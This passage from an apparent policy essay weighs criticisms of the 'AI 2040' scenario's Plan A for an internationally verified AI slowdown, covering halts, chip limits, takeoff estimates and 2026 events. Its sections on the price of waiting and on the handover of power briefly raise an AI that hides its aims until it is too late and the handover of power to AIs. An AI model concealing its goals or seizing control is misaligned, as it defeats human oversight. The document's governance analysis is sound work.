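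*AI 2040* includes a halt as Plan S. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AIs to settle on wrong answers and press on. He hopes Plan A would produce enough warning signs to make leaders switch to Plan S.

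The authors sympathise with Plan S and think it might even be better than Plan A. A ban on training new systems is simpler than years of judgements about which systems are safe, so regulators are less likely to get it wrong. They mainly object that a halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Developers would then resume the race having learned less about alignment than under Plan A, because they would have had only older systems to study. The choice between the plans depends largely on how long a deal could last and how heavily alignment research relies on advanced AI.

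Some critics would prolong a halt by dismantling the factories and machines that produce advanced chips. A covert project could then buy few new chips, but the ones it already had would matter more. For example, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips offers little advantage while data centres are plentiful, but might offer a large one if they were gone.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has sketched pathways built on narrower AI tools. A tool for designing proteins, for example, can speed up medicine without planning or acting on its own. Relying on such tools avoids part of Plan A's containment problem, but only if they are good enough that companies and armies don't also want general agents. If a general agent does the same job for a tenth of the price, someone has to stop people from building it, which would require much of Plan A's inspection system.

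In a follow-up post titled *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen (2026), who led the work on *AI 2040*, asks others to write detailed scenarios for rival plans, including a halt, limits on chip stocks modelled on arms control, and a single international AI project. He says nobody has publicly worked through any of these in as much depth as Plan A. Plan A's advantage over them may therefore partly reflect the greater effort put into it.

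### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, who advised the authors, describes *AI 2040* as an optimistic forecast and objects that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the handover of power to AIs in 2040 could be the authors' ideal or only the best outcome they consider feasible. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Larsen replies that a supplement separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement helps, but most readers will see only the story and the year in its title.

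Ngo also thinks the story overemphasizes the race with China. He expects AI to disrupt domestic politics enough to make both governments cautious before superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz answers that officials in Washington already think in terms of a race, so they would dismiss a story that ignored it. Both could be right, since a story that uses officials' assumptions can persuade them and also make those assumptions harder to change.

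Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism if the question is whether the United States will adopt Plan A, and its authors think it probably won't. But assuming adoption is reasonable when the question is whether the plan would work if adopted, because that question is about whether the target can be reached, not how likely it is to be reached.

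A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post points out that the government in the scenario never takes over the AI companies, though US law might allow it and many voters dislike the companies. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was close, they might well prefer a takeover to letting private firms develop it under a treaty.

### Frugal algorithms and open research

Plan A depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. If someone discovered an algorithm that could train a superintelligence on modest hardware, inspecting large data centres wouldn't help, and a rule making all research public would spread the discovery. Some critics would therefore restrict what AI researchers may publish.

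According to a reply on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such leaps have been rare, at least at levels of computing power far below the frontier. This is some reassurance, but researchers who could always get more chips had little reason to look for methods that use fewer. They would have more reason under a halt or a strict cap on chips. Under Plan A, chips stay plentiful, so the past record is still somewhat reassuring.

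Openness also conflicts with security, since governments normally want to keep dangerous knowledge from spies. Under Plan A, training methods are public, but the models are guarded and customers' use of them is private. A published method could still make publicly downloadable models more dangerous, and nobody could undo that. So open research seems to work against the plan's aim of keeping progress reversible, and steering developers towards larger training runs only partly solves this. Larsen also lists theft as an open question. In the story, governments are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent it. He says the training pause could continue if they weren't.

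### More chips if the deal breaks

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, compares the growing stock of chips under Plan A to dry tinder. The deal keeps companies from using these chips for an all-out race, but they could do so if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times more computing power.

Larsen estimates that a tenth of the research computing power would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship works in reverse, ten times more computing power would shorten a one-year takeoff to about two months. A deal that failed late could then leave the world worse off than no deal, unless it had already produced enough alignment research to compensate.

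The plan to destroy new data centres is essential because it is meant to prevent this, but it is also among the harder parts to believe. One critic doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially after hearing that China chose Canada because the United States could easily seize the sites. Larsen suggests another version of Plan A that limits chips more and algorithms less. That would leave less computing power to fuel this risk and would be easier to enforce.

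### The price of waiting

Delay also carries risks if superintelligence is close, because AI might help prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Alexander accepts on Astral Codex Ten that the danger from waiting would at some point exceed the danger from AI, but he thinks that point is decades away.

Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Plan A, asks what anyone could have learned by pausing in 2023 that would have made the models of 2026 safe. He argues that alignment has improved alongside capability because customers want AI that does what they ask. Larsen replies that Plan A scales AI quickly to expert level and pauses there, rather than stopping at the present level. This answers the complaint about pausing too early, but Tabarrok is right that "buy time" is still the plan's first principle. His argument about customers is weaker for an AI that hides its aims, because customers would have no reason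 to complain until it was too late.

For people who don't expect superintelligence soon, the restrictions have only drawbacks. Ramez Naam calls the proposals well-intentioned but authoritarian. Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic to the plan, agrees that adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. The economic projections add to sceptics' doubts. In the story, output grows by about 50% in 2032, which the economic commentator James Pethokoukis compares to fantasy. The case for a slowdown doesn't depend on that figure, but the story needs very fast growth to fund the generous payments that keep people content.

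Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests a compromise for people who disagree about the speed of progress. They could agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since developers have passed earlier warning signs with almost no hesitation. The triggers would also have to come early enough, and high unemployment might arrive only after AI had automated its own research.

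### Plan A's conditions at the end of 2026

Several events of 2026 resemble the early chapters of *AI 2040*, but none meets the conditions for the 2029 deal. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August and a wider one in September showed that a leading developer will sometimes pause. In both cases OpenAI decided what to pause and for how long, and its competitors could carry on. Under Plan A, everyone pauses and foreign inspectors verify that they have.

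Support for slowing down has grown inside the industry. Hamamoto reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the story, a president takes up this demand after an election. The real White House accord, which technology companies signed in September, is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside audits but not declaring chips to a rival. The United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is a necessary beginning but still far from letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

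The timing of the deal may be a bigger problem. *AI 2040* puts it in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have automated its own research. But in July 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of that automation happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and by November the AI Futures Project appeared to consider it more likely than not in 2027. On those dates, the deal would come too late, and so might the 2028 election that leads to it. By the group's own method, this would be an inconsistency between its plan and its predictions. To fix it, *AI 2040* would need an earlier deal and another reason for a president to propose it.

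In August 2026 the group changed the order of its plan, suggesting that the United States might regulate its own companies first and invite China to join later. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slowing American companies should slow Chinese ones too. One of the group's tentative options is a maximum level of risk enforced by independent assessors, which would be a safety target in this report's sense. Another is a minimum share of computing power for serving customers.

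Kokotajlo made a similar recommendation to a US Senate subcommittee in September. He cited estimates that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. Applying Larsen's estimate to a fivefold cut gives a takeoff about 3.5 times slower, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 4.3. Plan D's one-year takeoff would then last about three and a half years, longer than under Plan B and without that plan's sabotage. The cut would work only if every company near the frontier obeys and Chinese developers also slow down.

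Work on verification could start before any of these political questions are settled. Alexander expects the monitoring devices to take one or two years to develop. If AI could automate its own research by the end of 2028, development would have to start between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 for the devices to be ready by then, even if installing them took no time. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.
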